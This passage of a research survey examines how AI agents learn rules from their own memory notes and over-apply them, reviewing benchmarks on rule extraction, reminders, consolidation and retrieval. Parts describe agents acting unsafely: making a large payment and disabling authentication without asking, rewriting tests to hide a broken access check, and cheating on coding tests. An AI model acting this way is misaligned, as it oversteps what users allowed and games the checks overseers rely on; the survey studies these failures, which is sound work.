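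One type of rule has an exception. The guardian's class determines the size of the weapon, unless the guardian is a chirurgeon (an old word for surgeon), in which case only a "great" weapon works. The test uses a matched pair of guardians from a class that never appeared as a chirurgeon in the accounts. One is a chirurgeon and the other has a different role. An agent that applies the exception too widely would fail on the guardian who isn't a chirurgeon. Zheng and colleagues don't score the two cases separately, so we can't tell from their results how often this happened.

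Each model receives one score, from 0 to 1, for how well it states the rule and another for how efficiently it completes the quest. The second score is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency factor, which is 1 if the model succeeds on the first attempt and 0 if it needs as many attempts as trying every option would take.

On the rule with the exception, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for its actions and 0.00 for stating the rule. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.83 and 0.42, and people scored 0.78 and 1.00. Models can also be better at stating a rule than acting on it. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.03 for its actions and 0.42 for stating the rule on a task where class determined an extra action and role determined when to perform it. Across all models and tasks, the two scores were moderately correlated (0.54).

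A model can act correctly without learning the rule, by copying from the accounts. When there are few weapons to choose from, picking one that appears in the accounts often works. On one type of rule, the models' success followed the odds of such a guess being right more closely than the amount of evidence for the rule. A high score for actions is therefore weak evidence that a model has extracted a rule. A model may also respond to a pattern that it describes badly, so a low score for stating the rule doesn't necessarily mean that it missed the pattern.

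Zheng and colleagues also asked two of the models for the answer directly, without the quest. GPT-5.4-mini's direct accuracy was 0.10 higher than its quest score on weapon rules and 0.27 higher on rules about the order of steps. Stricter scoring in the quest can't explain these gaps, because the quest score gives partial credit for later attempts. The model lost some accuracy while carrying out the steps. Qwen3.5-27B's direct accuracy was also higher on weapon rules, by 0.20, but its quest score was 0.11 higher on rules about the order of steps, which the partial credit might explain.

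Methods designed to help models find rules gave modest gains on the weapon rules and no reliable gain on the rules about steps. One of these methods has the model revise a candidate rule against counterexamples. On the rule with the exception, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.33 to 0.65 and left GPT-5.4-mini's about the same (0.83 and 0.79).

This evidence is direct, but it probably understates what current models can do, because most of the models tested are small and the researchers limited each reply to 512 tokens. Only seven people took part in the human comparison.

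### When the condition no longer holds

A rule can also stop applying partway through a record. Suppose a user mentions that his cello is in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and then says that he has arrived. The assistant should remind him of the cello. But if he has already said that the driver reminded him to take it, the assistant should stay silent.

Zhang and colleagues built TriggerBench to test whether a model can connect a relevant fact or constraint with a later event. It provides only indirect evidence about recovering rules, because the user states the fact or constraint and the model doesn't have to infer it. In 289 cases, the model should stay silent. In some of these, the user has already dealt with the problem, and in others, a changed detail means that the user's action no longer breaks a self-imposed rule.

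More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 give reminders that were due but hardly helped it stay silent when the reason for a reminder had gone. Without reasoning, it gave 90% of the due reminders and stayed silent in 43% of the cases where it should have. The earlier figures of 98% and 44% were for high reasoning effort. GPT-4o, a much older model, gave only 63% of the due reminders but stayed silent in 83% of the cases where it should have.

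The comparison between models isn't entirely fair. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check short versions of the cases and repaired or removed those it couldn't solve, which may have favored GPT-4.1 and models like it. The negative cases also cover only three of the benchmark's five kinds of situation, while the positive cases cover all five. Neither problem affects the comparison of GPT-5.2 at different effort levels on the same cases.

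Longer conversations show why a model's failure to apply a rule is, on its own, a poor sign of restraint. When the researchers lengthened the dialogues from about 2,500 tokens to 40,000, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B improved from 70% to 83% on the negative cases but fell from 69% to 38% on the positive ones. The simplest explanation is that it lost track of the constraint and so could not misapply it. GPT-5.2 with high effort got slightly worse on both, scoring 93% on the negative cases and 40% on the positive ones.

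A clear request can improve recall with a smaller loss of correct silences. In some versions, the user explicitly asked for a reminder when he first mentioned the constraint. In situations like the cello one, this raised GPT-4.1's correct reminders from 57% to 100% but lowered its correct silences from 82% to 73%. Where the user had set himself a rule, such as a spending limit, correct silences stayed at 78%.

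Liu and Gabriel (2026) found a similar conflict in *PM-Bench*, which simulates a week of errands, though this evidence is also indirect. The agent has to carry out 81 tasks at the right time, keep track of cancellations and changes, and ignore 74 lures. A setup that automatically prompted the agent every 30 minutes to check for news handled changed tasks best but caused many false alarms. Among the competitive setups, an agent that kept a written list of pending tasks had the fewest false alarms, and its F1 score was 62.8%. The best setup, which let the agent choose whether to receive prompts to check for news, had an F1 score of 65.1%.

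### A system that mostly misses

Not every system built on extracted rules over-triggers. *Trace2Policy* describes a logistics company's effort to automate decisions on appeals about damaged shipments. A language model wrote the first rules from 476 records of auditors' work, people revised them over eight rounds, and programmers turned them into ordinary code, so the results are only partly direct evidence about language models. If rejecting an appeal counts as the positive case, the program made 13 false positives on the 139 held-out cases, compared with the 23 false negatives mentioned earlier.

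These counts understate how lopsided the errors were, because there were only 32 cases to reject and 107 to approve. The program correctly rejected 9 of the 32, a recall of 28%, and wrongly rejected 13 of the 107, a false positive rate of 12%. Part of the reason is that the program is designed never to consult a language model and to approve any appeal that the evidence doesn't settle. With that default, even a poor set of rules would produce few false positives. When the researchers let a language model decide the unsettled cases instead, false rejections on another set of 1,462 appeals rose from 59 to 140.

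The rules have a quite different effect when a language model applies them. On the same 139 cases, Opus 4.6 without any rules caught 56% of the appeals it should have rejected and wrongly rejected about 9% of the others. These figures rose to 63% and about 22% with the first, model-written rules, and to 90% and about 26% with the revised rules. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. Written rules made the model more likely to reject appeals, and revising them mainly improved recall. Overall accuracy fell from 83% without rules to 77% with the revised ones, because appeals that deserve approval are much more common.

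This pattern didn't hold on 993 cases from the company's daily work, where Opus with the revised rules caught only 12% of the appeals it should have rejected. The direction of the errors may depend as much on the cases and how the system presents them as on the rules.

One mistake came from the record itself. In the third round, the team added a rule to reject an appeal if a certain liability code applied. The company's software displays the current code, which a reviewer might have assigned during the same audit, and not the original one, so a model couldn't extract the right condition from the screen. Accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in the fifth round, on a sample of at most 20 cases, and recovered once the rule used the reviewer's words instead.

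The researchers also tried their revision process on the legal question of whether evidence is hearsay. Hearsay is roughly a statement made outside court and used to prove that its content is true. A statement used for another purpose, such as to show that a person had received a warning, is a near miss. People wrote and revised these rules, so this evidence is indirect.

The first revision aimed at hearsay that the models had missed. Opus's accuracy on standard hearsay rose from 74% to 95%, but its accuracy on near misses, which are statements used for another purpose, fell from 93% to 50%. Kimi K2.5's accuracy on near misses fell from 79% to 29%. A second revision explained the difference between using a statement's content and using the fact that someone made it. Accuracy on near misses then rose to 100% for Opus and 86% for Kimi, though Opus fell to 84% on standard hearsay. There were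 only 19 standard hearsay cases and 14 near misses, and the researchers had seen some of Opus's errors on them before the first revision. The results still show that a revision that fixes missed cases can reduce accuracy on near misses.

### Extraction and restraint as separate abilities

An agent that has extracted a rule and keeps applying it to the right cases can still become worse at withholding it from the wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues could check this because the first rule in each chain stays in force while the agent learns three more. With Dynamic Cheatsheet and Sol, the false positive rate for the first rule rose from 0.6% to 22.5% by the fourth level. With ACE and Luna, it rose from 5% to 16%. Over the same period, recall for the first rule changed by no more than three points.

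The earlier calculation for an agent with 23 rules used a fixed error rate of 1% per rule. If each new rule also makes the older ones less precise, the share of jobs with an unwanted action grows faster than in that calculation.

Models can improve at extraction without losing restraint, though. Moving from Luna to Sol with ACE raised recall by 56 points and slightly lowered the false positive rate. With GEPA, the same change raised recall by 42 points and the false positive rate by 30 points. The better model made extraction much easier with both methods, but restraint depended on what the agent wrote down. In TriggerBench, where the model didn't have to write anything down, GPT-5.2 recalled the constraint almost every time, yet still spoke up in more than half of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Better rule-writing wouldn't fix this, because the model errs when deciding whether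 to speak.

None of these studies combines all the conditions of the bookkeeping example. TRACE has long records and deliberate near misses, but its rules are already written out and its published scores combine the two kinds of error. Qiu and colleagues separate the errors and make the agent infer the rule, but the agent works on short tasks and learns from a few explicit corrections. An agent that reads months of its own work has longer records and vaguer feedback, and nobody marks ITA Airways as the case to learn from.

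## How a rule becomes too broad when the model writes it

An agent that learns from its own records may only see cases where the rule applied. Suppose the user never states the variance-note rule but asks for a note each time, and every reconciliation on record has a threshold. "Add a note to every reconciliation" and "add a note when there is a threshold" then fit the record equally well, however many such jobs it contains. Only a reconciliation with no threshold and no note would rule out the broader rule.

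### What positive examples can teach

E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learning from positive examples in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). His learner has to identify a language, meaning a set of strings. It receives an endless sequence of strings from the language, in which every string in the language eventually appears, and it guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it, whatever the order of the strings. Gold showed that if the possible languages include every finite one and at least one infinite one, no learner can succeed on all of them.

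The proof also applies to the scope of a rule. Suppose a rule could cover any finite selection from an endless list of kinds of case, or the whole list. An adversary shows the learner examples of the first kind until it guesses that the rule covers only that kind. The learner must eventually guess this, because it might be true. The adversary then adds the second kind until the learner guesses those two, and continues down the list. If the rule covers the whole list, the learner never stops changing its guess. It could avoid this by guessing the whole list, but if the rule covered only the kinds shown so far, no later positive example would contradict that guess.

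Positive examples alone can sometimes teach a rule's limits. Gold's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires an infinite set of possibilities, the worst possible order of examples and a learner that ends up exactly right. With only two candidates for the variance-note rule, a learner can start with the narrower one and switch if a note ever appears on a reconciliation without a threshold. Even then, a positive example can show that a rule is too narrow, but never that it is too broad.

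There is also a reason to prefer the narrower rule from the start. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference*, call it the size principle. If someone draws n examples at random from a rule's scope, and the scope h contains |h| equally likely kinds of case, then

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

provided that h covers all the examples. Otherwise the probability is zero. Compare a scope of 20 kinds of case with one of 100, both of which cover everything seen so far. Each example is five times as likely under the narrower scope, so three examples favor it by a factor of 5³ = 125. Even if the broader rule had seemed ten times as plausible beforehand, the narrower one would now be ahead by 12.5 to 1. If the rule really covered all 100 kinds, it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to come from the same 20.

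This depends on how the examples came about. If jobs arrive without regard to the rule, and the learner only finds out that each one gets a note, both rules predict the notes equally well and the factor is 1. The coincidence is then evidence about the company, which perhaps sets a threshold for everything, and not about the rule. The examples can also be a mixture. If there are 100 kinds of case, and each example is equally likely to be drawn from the rule's scope or to arrive at random, three examples favor the narrower rule by a factor of 27.

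Agents' records mostly resemble the case where the factor is 1, because users send jobs when they need work done. A colleague who picks three reconciliations to show when to add a note is instead sampling from the rule's scope. Some memory systems do select their records, but usually by whether the agent succeeded or failed, which isn't the same as sampling from a rule's scope.

A learner that follows the size principle can also end up with a rule that is too narrow, since the narrowest rule that fits the examples is a list of the exact cases seen. GPT-6-Luna's notes in the airline task were lists of this kind. Rules learned from positive examples can therefore be too broad or too narrow, and only experiments can show which errors models make.

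### Notes from harmless sessions

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied the notes models write when nobody is trying to mislead them. The evidence is direct because each model worked from notes it had written itself.

In the main experiment, an agent worked on one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and saved a note. Pairing each chore with six versions of the reply gave 120 sessions per model. After one deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

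The researchers then loaded a note into a new session with a much riskier task. A language model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the new tasks. In 200 of the new tasks, the agent could find a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, nobody was available to ask, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. An episode counted as unsafe if the agent acted without asking or checking.

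For example, one user wants the agent to apply settings for a month-end payment run that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. With no note, Sonnet 4.6 never applied the settings without asking first in ten attempts. With the note about confirmation, it applied them all ten times without comment.

Across four groups of tasks, notes raised the share of unsafe episodes from below 1% to between 66% and 81% for Sonnet 4.6, and to between 35% and 58% for Opus 4.7. This happened even though the new session's instructions told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted. All the notes came from coding chores, but they did about as much harm in everyday tasks, such as canceling a care visit.

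Most of the notes were too broad. Across five Claude models, between 69% and 94% of the notes stated a standing rule. A model rated each instruction and each note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93% of the 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them, by about two levels on average.

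The setup partly encouraged a broad rule. A reasonable person might think that "you don't need to keep asking me" covers later chores too. The agent also had instructions to write a note about the user that would help in future sessions, which makes a general preference a natural thing to record. But permission to delete scratch files without asking hardly extends to making a $1.2 million payment.

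This objection applies less to a second version of the experiment, in which the user said "you should prioritize speed here". The word "here" limited the preference to that task, but only 32 of 575 notes included the limit. One note recorded that the user valued speed and preferred fast execution to extra confirmation. With that note, Sonnet 4.6 later fixed an unreliable login system by turning on an option that lets people in without authentication. Notes of this type led to unsafe actions in 51% to 72% of Sonnet 4.6's episodes and 13% to 28% of Opus 4.7's.

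### A repair that becomes a habit

Another experiment from Liang and colleagues is closer to the bookkeeping example. Programmers write tests to check that code does what it should. In the practice tasks, the code was correct and the agent couldn't edit it, but a test still checked for the old behavior. The project's history showed that someone had changed the code on purpose, so the right repair was to update the test. Each agent did ten of these tasks and kept a note about them, which often came down to updating the test whenever it disagreed with code the agent couldn't edit.

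The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases. The test was right and the frozen code contained a broken safeguard, such as a faulty access check, so the agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. These cases are near misses because the request was worded the same as during practice, and the agent again found a failing test and code it couldn't edit.

All ten practice jobs fit both "update the test when it disagrees with the code" and "update the test when someone changed the code on purpose", much as a run of reconciliations with thresholds fits both versions of the variance-note rule. But in this experiment the missing condition was available in the project's history, so an agent could have written it down.

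In one case, a permission check gave an unknown role the rights of an administrator. Agents with notes hid this defect in 33 of 60 attempts, compared with none of 15 without memory. In 30 of those 33, the rewritten test required the program to let an unknown role delete things, so a later fix to the code would make the test fail. One Opus 4.7 agent noticed the bug and rewrote the test anyway.

The same notes also affected behavior on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% with the notes. Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%.

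The right scope is less clear in a third group of experiments. Some users asked for kindness after a painful event. With notes from these conversations, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of errors in the user's math solutions, up from 22%. Other users complained that gentle feedback had let their mistakes through. Notes from those conversations led Opus 4.7 to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The mistake was to invent flaws, which strict feedback doesn't require. Applying the preference to the next argument isn't over-triggering, because someone who asks for strict feedback probably wants it there too.

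All these experiments test notes only in cases where the notes shouldn't apply, so they measure false positive rates but not recall. Because the scenarios were designed to provoke the failure, the rates also don't show how often it happens in normal use.

### Faulty writing and faulty use

A note can go wrong when the model writes it or when a model later applies it. To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues also gave agents the raw transcript of the earlier session instead of a note. The transcript shows how little was at stake in the original chore, so its scope can't be too broad, and any error it causes must come from how the agent uses it. The table compares notes and transcripts. "Unsafe" is the share of unsafe episodes in the 200 tasks where the agent should have asked the user, averaged over coding and everyday tasks. "Hidden" is the share of episodes in which the agent changed the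 test so that it no longer caught the broken safeguard.

| Model | Unsafe: no memory | Unsafe: transcript | Unsafe: note | Hidden: no memory | Hidden: transcript | Hidden: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
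| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

In the safeguard cases, turning the record into a note seems to have caused most of the harm. Sonnet 5 hid 82% of the defects when given its own notes and 1% when given transcripts of the same ten sessions. Sonnet 4.6 is the exception, since transcripts alone raised its rate considerably. Fable 5's transcript result means little because a safety filter ended 91% of those sessions. Each model wrote only six sets of notes, which the researchers reused in hundreds of episodes, so a few unusual notes could shift a model's rate a lot. That may be why Opus 4.8's rate was 41% after ten practice sessions but 18% after fifteen.

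The results on the permission tasks are more mixed. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in a third of episodes when given transcripts alone, so a badly written note isn't necessary for some of the failures. Some tasks asked the agent to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. On these, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of episodes with either form of memory.

Narrow wording didn't protect the agent much either. Notes at level 2 or below on the five-level scale led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6, the only model tested from another company, stated a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, but those notes still made it less safe.

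One result suggests that the content of the note matters. When the memory file already contained a long profile of the user's unrelated interests, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its average unsafe rate fell from 80% to 53%. The standing rules it did write were about as harmful as before.

A transcript is an imperfect stand-in for a correctly limited note because it differs from a note in length and format as well as scope. An agent might follow a one-line instruction more readily than an old conversation even if both had the same scope.

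Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, give a rough breakdown of failures on more ordinary tasks, such as household chores in a text game and customer service for a shop. They collected 355 cases in which an agent failed with memory but had solved the same task in all three attempts without it. A language model compared the failed and successful runs to find the cause. It attributed 70 failures to a wrong memory item, 41 to a valid item applied outside its scope, 45 to a misused item, and 28 to following one item when a better one was available. It found no link to memory in the remaining 171.

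Wrong items caused more failures overall than valid items applied out of scope, though an item can be wrong for reasons unrelated to breadth. The proportions depend on the memory system. With ExpeL, 31 of 101 failures came from a wrong item and 5 from an out-of-scope one. With a system that stores workflows from successful runs, 2 of 68 failures came from a wrong item and 11 from an out-of-scope one.

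Lee and colleagues attribute the wrong lessons to missing information in the record. A run usually comes with only one label, success or failure, so the model that writes the lesson has to guess which of the many actions mattered and under what conditions. In one of their examples, ExpeL's rule for a household game was that a task involving a lamp ends once the object is next to the lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule. When the researchers let agents look up the run behind each lesson, failures from wrong or out-of-scope lessons fell from 26 to 13.

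### Rewriting the same notes again and again

In many memory systems, a model keeps rewriting the stored notes as new jobs come in, merging some and rewording others. This is often called consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of prolonged consolidation in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. The evidence is direct in that models wrote the lessons, but most of the tests measure overall success, which can fall because lessons are too broad, too narrow or wrong.

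Their most striking experiment used 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver has to work out how colored grids change. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. When it wrote the lessons in one pass, it still solved 18 or 19 of the puzzles. When it updated its lessons after every puzzle, it solved only 10 of them after ten rounds. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles that the model failed, but in the main text this is roughly the share it solved.)

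The perfect starting score probably exaggerates the loss, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved. They also ran a larger version with 33 puzzles and ten attempts at each. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle at least once, but only 58.5% of its attempts succeeded. After ten rounds of rewriting, the success rate was 38.5%, and the model never solved 13 of the puzzles. That 20-point drop is still large, given that the model's lessons came from correct solutions to the same puzzles.

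Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined what goes wrong in the notes themselves using ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. An agent worked through a sequence of 15 tasks. In one version it built a fresh memory for each task, and in the other it merged everything into one growing memory. A language model labeled every entry as normal, overgeneralized, too specific or garbage. Overgeneralized entries accumulated about five times as fast in the merged memory, and garbage about twenty times as fast. The paper shows the underlying counts only in a chart, and the share of entries that were too broad can't be worked out from these ratios.

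In one overgeneralized entry, a lighter, fire source or oven "may be necessary" to change the state of a substance. This is true for boiling but not freezing. A memory bank from the same environment, written after a single round of consolidation, had a more careful version with conditions that the broad entry lacks: use the stove for boiling if it works, and a lighter if the stove is broken.

A rule can also keep its condition but state it too vaguely to show when the rule applies. After 20 rounds, all 17 entries in one memory bank began with "some", as in "some conductivity tasks" or "some recipe tasks", with no indication of which tasks. Only one of the 16 entries from the first round began that way. The average test score fell from 7.5 to −8.7 over the same period, although the wording may have caused only a small part of the drop.

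Two types of task in ALFWorld, a household game, are something like near misses of each other. In one, the agent picks up an object and puts it somewhere. In the other, it also cleans the object before putting it down. The more often the model rewrote its lessons on one type, the worse the agent did on the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute this to lessons that had lost their preconditions and so seemed relevant to both types.

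They also tried to find out which part of the update does the damage, by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do with its lessons on the grid puzzles:

| Update procedure | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43% |
| Add lessons only | 50% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64% |
| Add lessons only, without seeing earlier ones | 70% |
| No lessons, only the original solutions | 77% |

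Without any memory, the model solved 39% of the puzzles. The figures don't clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Removing the model's ability to rewrite and delete lessons raised the score by 7 points, which is three or four of the 50 test puzzles. Hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20. This 20-point gain didn't appear when the model updated its lessons after every eight puzzles instead of every one, so it may come from the number of updates.

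A model's earlier notes could mislead it in the bookkeeping case. Once "add a note to every reconciliation" is in memory, each new reconciliation with a threshold looks like confirmation of that rule. A model that reads the same job without the rule in memory might notice the threshold.

More capable models still had the problem. In one test, coding agents could inspect, revise or delete their own notes. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without memory. With memory, it reached 80% early on but fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no memory.

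Keeping the original records worked well in these tests. Over repeated runs of the household game, GPT-5.4-mini averaged a 91% success rate with summaries of individual past runs, compared with 57% to 75% with three systems that write general lessons. But these tests mainly reward finishing the task. The transcripts in *The Memory Trap* still made some agents less safe, so keeping original records doesn't guarantee restraint.

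### Prompts that ask for general rules

Sometimes developers ask the model for broad rules. *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that learns rules for the video game Minecraft and for ALFWorld. Its extraction prompt tells the model to write "general and universal rules" that aren't tied to any specific item or tool. The prompt in *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps this wording.

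Asking for general rules makes sense in these games because the agent needs to predict when an action will fail, and a rule about stone pickaxes and iron ore would be little help with other materials. After failing to mine iron with a stone pickaxe, the agent learns that mining fails if the tool isn't right for the material. This rule is general partly because it doesn't specify which tool is right for which material, so a model still has to decide that each time.

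WALL-E also uses a program to check its rules against records of both failed and successful actions, and discards any rule that mispredicts an outcome. Many memory systems lack this safeguard. A single success would eliminate a rule that mining always fails. The same check could remove "add a note to every reconciliation", but only if the record contained a reconciliation without a threshold. WALL-E then keeps a small set of rules that together correct as many of the model's wrong predictions as possible, which favors broad rules over narrow ones.

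WALL-E completed 95% of its ALFWorld tasks after six rounds of learning, so asking for general rules is compatible with good performance when the record contains failures. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the request or measure how the rules handle near misses. Measuring the effect would require running the same records through the prompt with and without the request, then testing both sets of rules on positive cases and near misses. No such experiment seems to have been published.

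Two results from other studies suggest the wording could matter. In *Phantom Guardrails*, the unsupported guards disappeared once the instruction no longer presupposed failures. When Qiu and colleagues explained the labels to Luna, ACE's notes became broader, which raised both recall and the false positive rate.

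## Why a stored rule fires on a case that only looks similar

If the model wrote the variance-note rule correctly in March, including its condition, then an unwanted note in April must come from either the search that selects rules for the new job or the model's decision about what to do with the selected rules.

### Searching by similarity

Most memory systems search with embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The software keeps one list for each stored rule, computes another for the new task, and compares the two by their cosine similarity:

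cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. The software then returns every rule that scores above a cutoff, or the few with the highest scores.

These invented scores show how well the variance-note rule might match five new tasks:

| New task | Should the agent add a note? | Similarity to the rule |
|---|---|---|
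| Reconcile the two accounts for May, variance threshold 200 euros | Yes | 0.91 |
| Reconcile the two accounts for June, last year's threshold no longer applies | No | 0.90 |
| Reconcile the two accounts for April | No | 0.86 |
| Compare the ledger with the bank statement and explain any gap above 300 euros | Yes | 0.78 |
| Translate an email | No | 0.15 |

A cutoff of 0.5 removes only the email. Excluding the June job would require a cutoff above 0.90, but the agent would then not see the rule on the fourth task, where it needs a note. A cutoff of 0.88 lets in one of the two positive cases and one of the two near misses, which is no better than chance. No cutoff can separate the two groups if any near miss scores higher than a positive case.

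A stored rule can fire on a case that doesn't meet its condition because the condition is only a small part of what the rule's text is about. Suppose the rule's embedding has length 1, and a share s of its squared length comes from the threshold while the rest comes from accounts, reconciliations and notes. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly. A job that matches the rule in everything except the threshold has a similarity of √(1 − s), which is about 0.95 if s is 0.1. A job that matches the whole rule, including the threshold, but also contains unrelated material that adds a component of length d in a new direction has a lower similarity of 1/√(1 + d²), or about 0.89, if d is 0.5.

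The retrievers that Ding and colleagues tested behaved much like this, often returning the conflicting skill along with the right one.

Developers can add other signals to the score. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, combine three:

score = λ₁ · cosine similarity + λ₂ · tool overlap + λ₃ · overlap with the skill's goal and steps

The λs are weights, and tool overlap is the number of tools the task and the skill share, divided by the number that appear in either. This should help exclude skills that need the wrong tools. It does little for the April job, which uses the same tools and nearly the same steps as the March job, so the extra terms are high for both.

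Another option is to have a language model choose among the search results. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents that received memories from other kinds of programming task. When a model picked the three most helpful memories out of the 20 most similar, the agents solved 59.8% of tasks within three attempts, averaged over three benchmarks. They solved 63.0% when they received the three most similar memories, 60.8% when the model rewrote the memories to suit the new task, and 58.4% with no memory. Kim and colleagues suspect that it's hard to tell at the start of a long task which knowledge the agent will need later. The differences amount to a few tasks per benchmark, though. The scores also measure overall success, so a model might be good at rejecting near misses but bad at spotting useful memories.

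Retrieving the variance-note rule in April isn't a mistake in itself. The more important question is why an agent with the rule in its prompt would add the note even though the rule doesn't apply.

### Following the retrieved example

The probability of each token a language model writes depends on everything in the prompt. The retrieved rule puts the words "add a variance note" in the prompt, but no text there marks the missing threshold. To act correctly in April, the model has to respond to the threshold's absence even though the prompt describes the action. This is a plausible but unestablished reason for over-triggering.

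The model may also treat the retrieval of a rule as evidence that the rule is probably relevant. That's a fair assumption in many systems, but it can be badly misleading when near misses are common. In the earlier example, 5% of jobs were positive cases and 10% were near misses. If a search returned the rule for all of these jobs and no others, the agent should apply it in only one of every three cases where it was retrieved.

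*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely agents follow what they retrieve. The evidence is indirect because these agents reuse complete records of earlier tasks rather than rules extracted from them. One agent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, another plans the path of a self-driving car, and a third classifies attacks on networks of connected devices. For each new task, the agent gets the one to four most similar past tasks and what it did in each. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

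For every task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar the new input was to the retrieved input and how similar the new output was to the retrieved output. For the hospital agent, they compared the questions by their embeddings and the programs with a code plagiarism detector. The two similarities rose together in all three agents, a pattern they call the experience-following property. They found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the driving task.

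This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so a driver who had never seen the earlier scene might choose a similar path. The charts also plot running averages over the whole sequence of tasks. As the memory fills up, the agent finds closer matches, so average similarity rises, and any other average that rises over the same period will appear strongly related to it.

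A control experiment on the driving agent gives better evidence. The researchers kept the same retrieved examples for each task but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. Performance changed at once, and since nothing else differed, the stored answers must have influenced the new ones. When the agent saved every run, or let a language model decide which runs to save, the gap between its own records and the corrected ones widened over time, because bad answers in memory led to more bad answers, which were then stored too. Adding noise to the agent's initial memories also made performance drop rapidly, within 500 tasks.

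An agent benefits from following stored examples if the examples are good. The hospital agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 records. Saving every run lowered this to 13.0%, while saving only the runs with correct answers raised it to 38.9%.

Checking whether the stored answer was correct doesn't help with near misses, however. The March reconciliation was correct, including its note, but it is the wrong example for April. Xiong and colleagues noticed a related problem with records that often matched new tasks closely, but whose outputs differed from what the agent then produced. They treat these records as poor examples that force the agent to rely on its own reasoning. But on a near miss the agent should depart from the example, so a low match between outputs can result from either a bad record or good restraint.

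Their remedy was to delete records that had guided tasks with poor average results, which raised the hospital agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. For that agent, the software deleted any record that had guided at least five tasks with an average success rate of 70% or lower. Suppose the variance-note rule met the same test. If it led to a correct result in eight of ten jobs, the software would keep it, and the agent would go on making the kind of mistake it made in the other two. If it did so in six of ten, the software would delete it, and the agent would forget the note on the jobs that need one. Deletion makes sense for a memory that is generally bad, but the agent only needs to apply this rule when its condition is met.

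### A stronger preference for the wrong tool

Lin and colleagues studied the moment when an agent chooses a tool. Their skills came from records of earlier runs, so the evidence is direct. A plain skill in their experiments has a goal, a procedure and a list of tools, but no condition for using it, so it is closer to "add a variance note to a reconciliation" than to the complete rule.

For the main test, they selected situations in which the search returns a skill that resembles the task but doesn't fit it. Just before the agent writes the name of a function, they read off the model's logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. From these they calculated a wrong-tool margin:

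margin = highest logit among similar but wrong tools − highest logit among the correct tool and abstaining

A positive margin means that the model gives a wrong tool a higher probability than the best alternative. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, a margin of m makes the wrong token eᵐ times as likely as that alternative. The last column of the table gives this factor.

| What the prompt contains | Wrong-tool margin | Wrong token more likely by a factor of |
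|---|---|---|
| No skills | 7.31 | 1,500 |
| Two plain skills | 10.71 | 45,000 |
| Two skills padded with irrelevant text | 6.60 | 740 |
| Two skills padded with more procedure | 5.14 | 170 |
| Two skills with explicit limits | 2.26 | 10 |

Plain skills raised the model's margin in favor of the wrong tool by 47%, from 7.31 to 10.71, an effect Lin and colleagues call the Skill Imitation Trap. The model already strongly preferred the wrong tool without skills, so in a typical case it would have chosen that tool either way, and the 47% rise doesn't mean 47% more mistakes. Much of the error seems to come from the request's resemblance to the tool, and the retrieved skill adds to it. With explicit limits, the margin still favored the wrong tool, although Lin and colleagues report that the agent called wrong tools less often than with plain skills.

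The explicit limits are four extra fields in each skill, which the researchers call boundary fields. For the variance note they might read as follows:

- Applicability conditions: the reconciliation has a variance threshold.
- Risk cues: the request looks like an earlier reconciliation but doesn't set a threshold.
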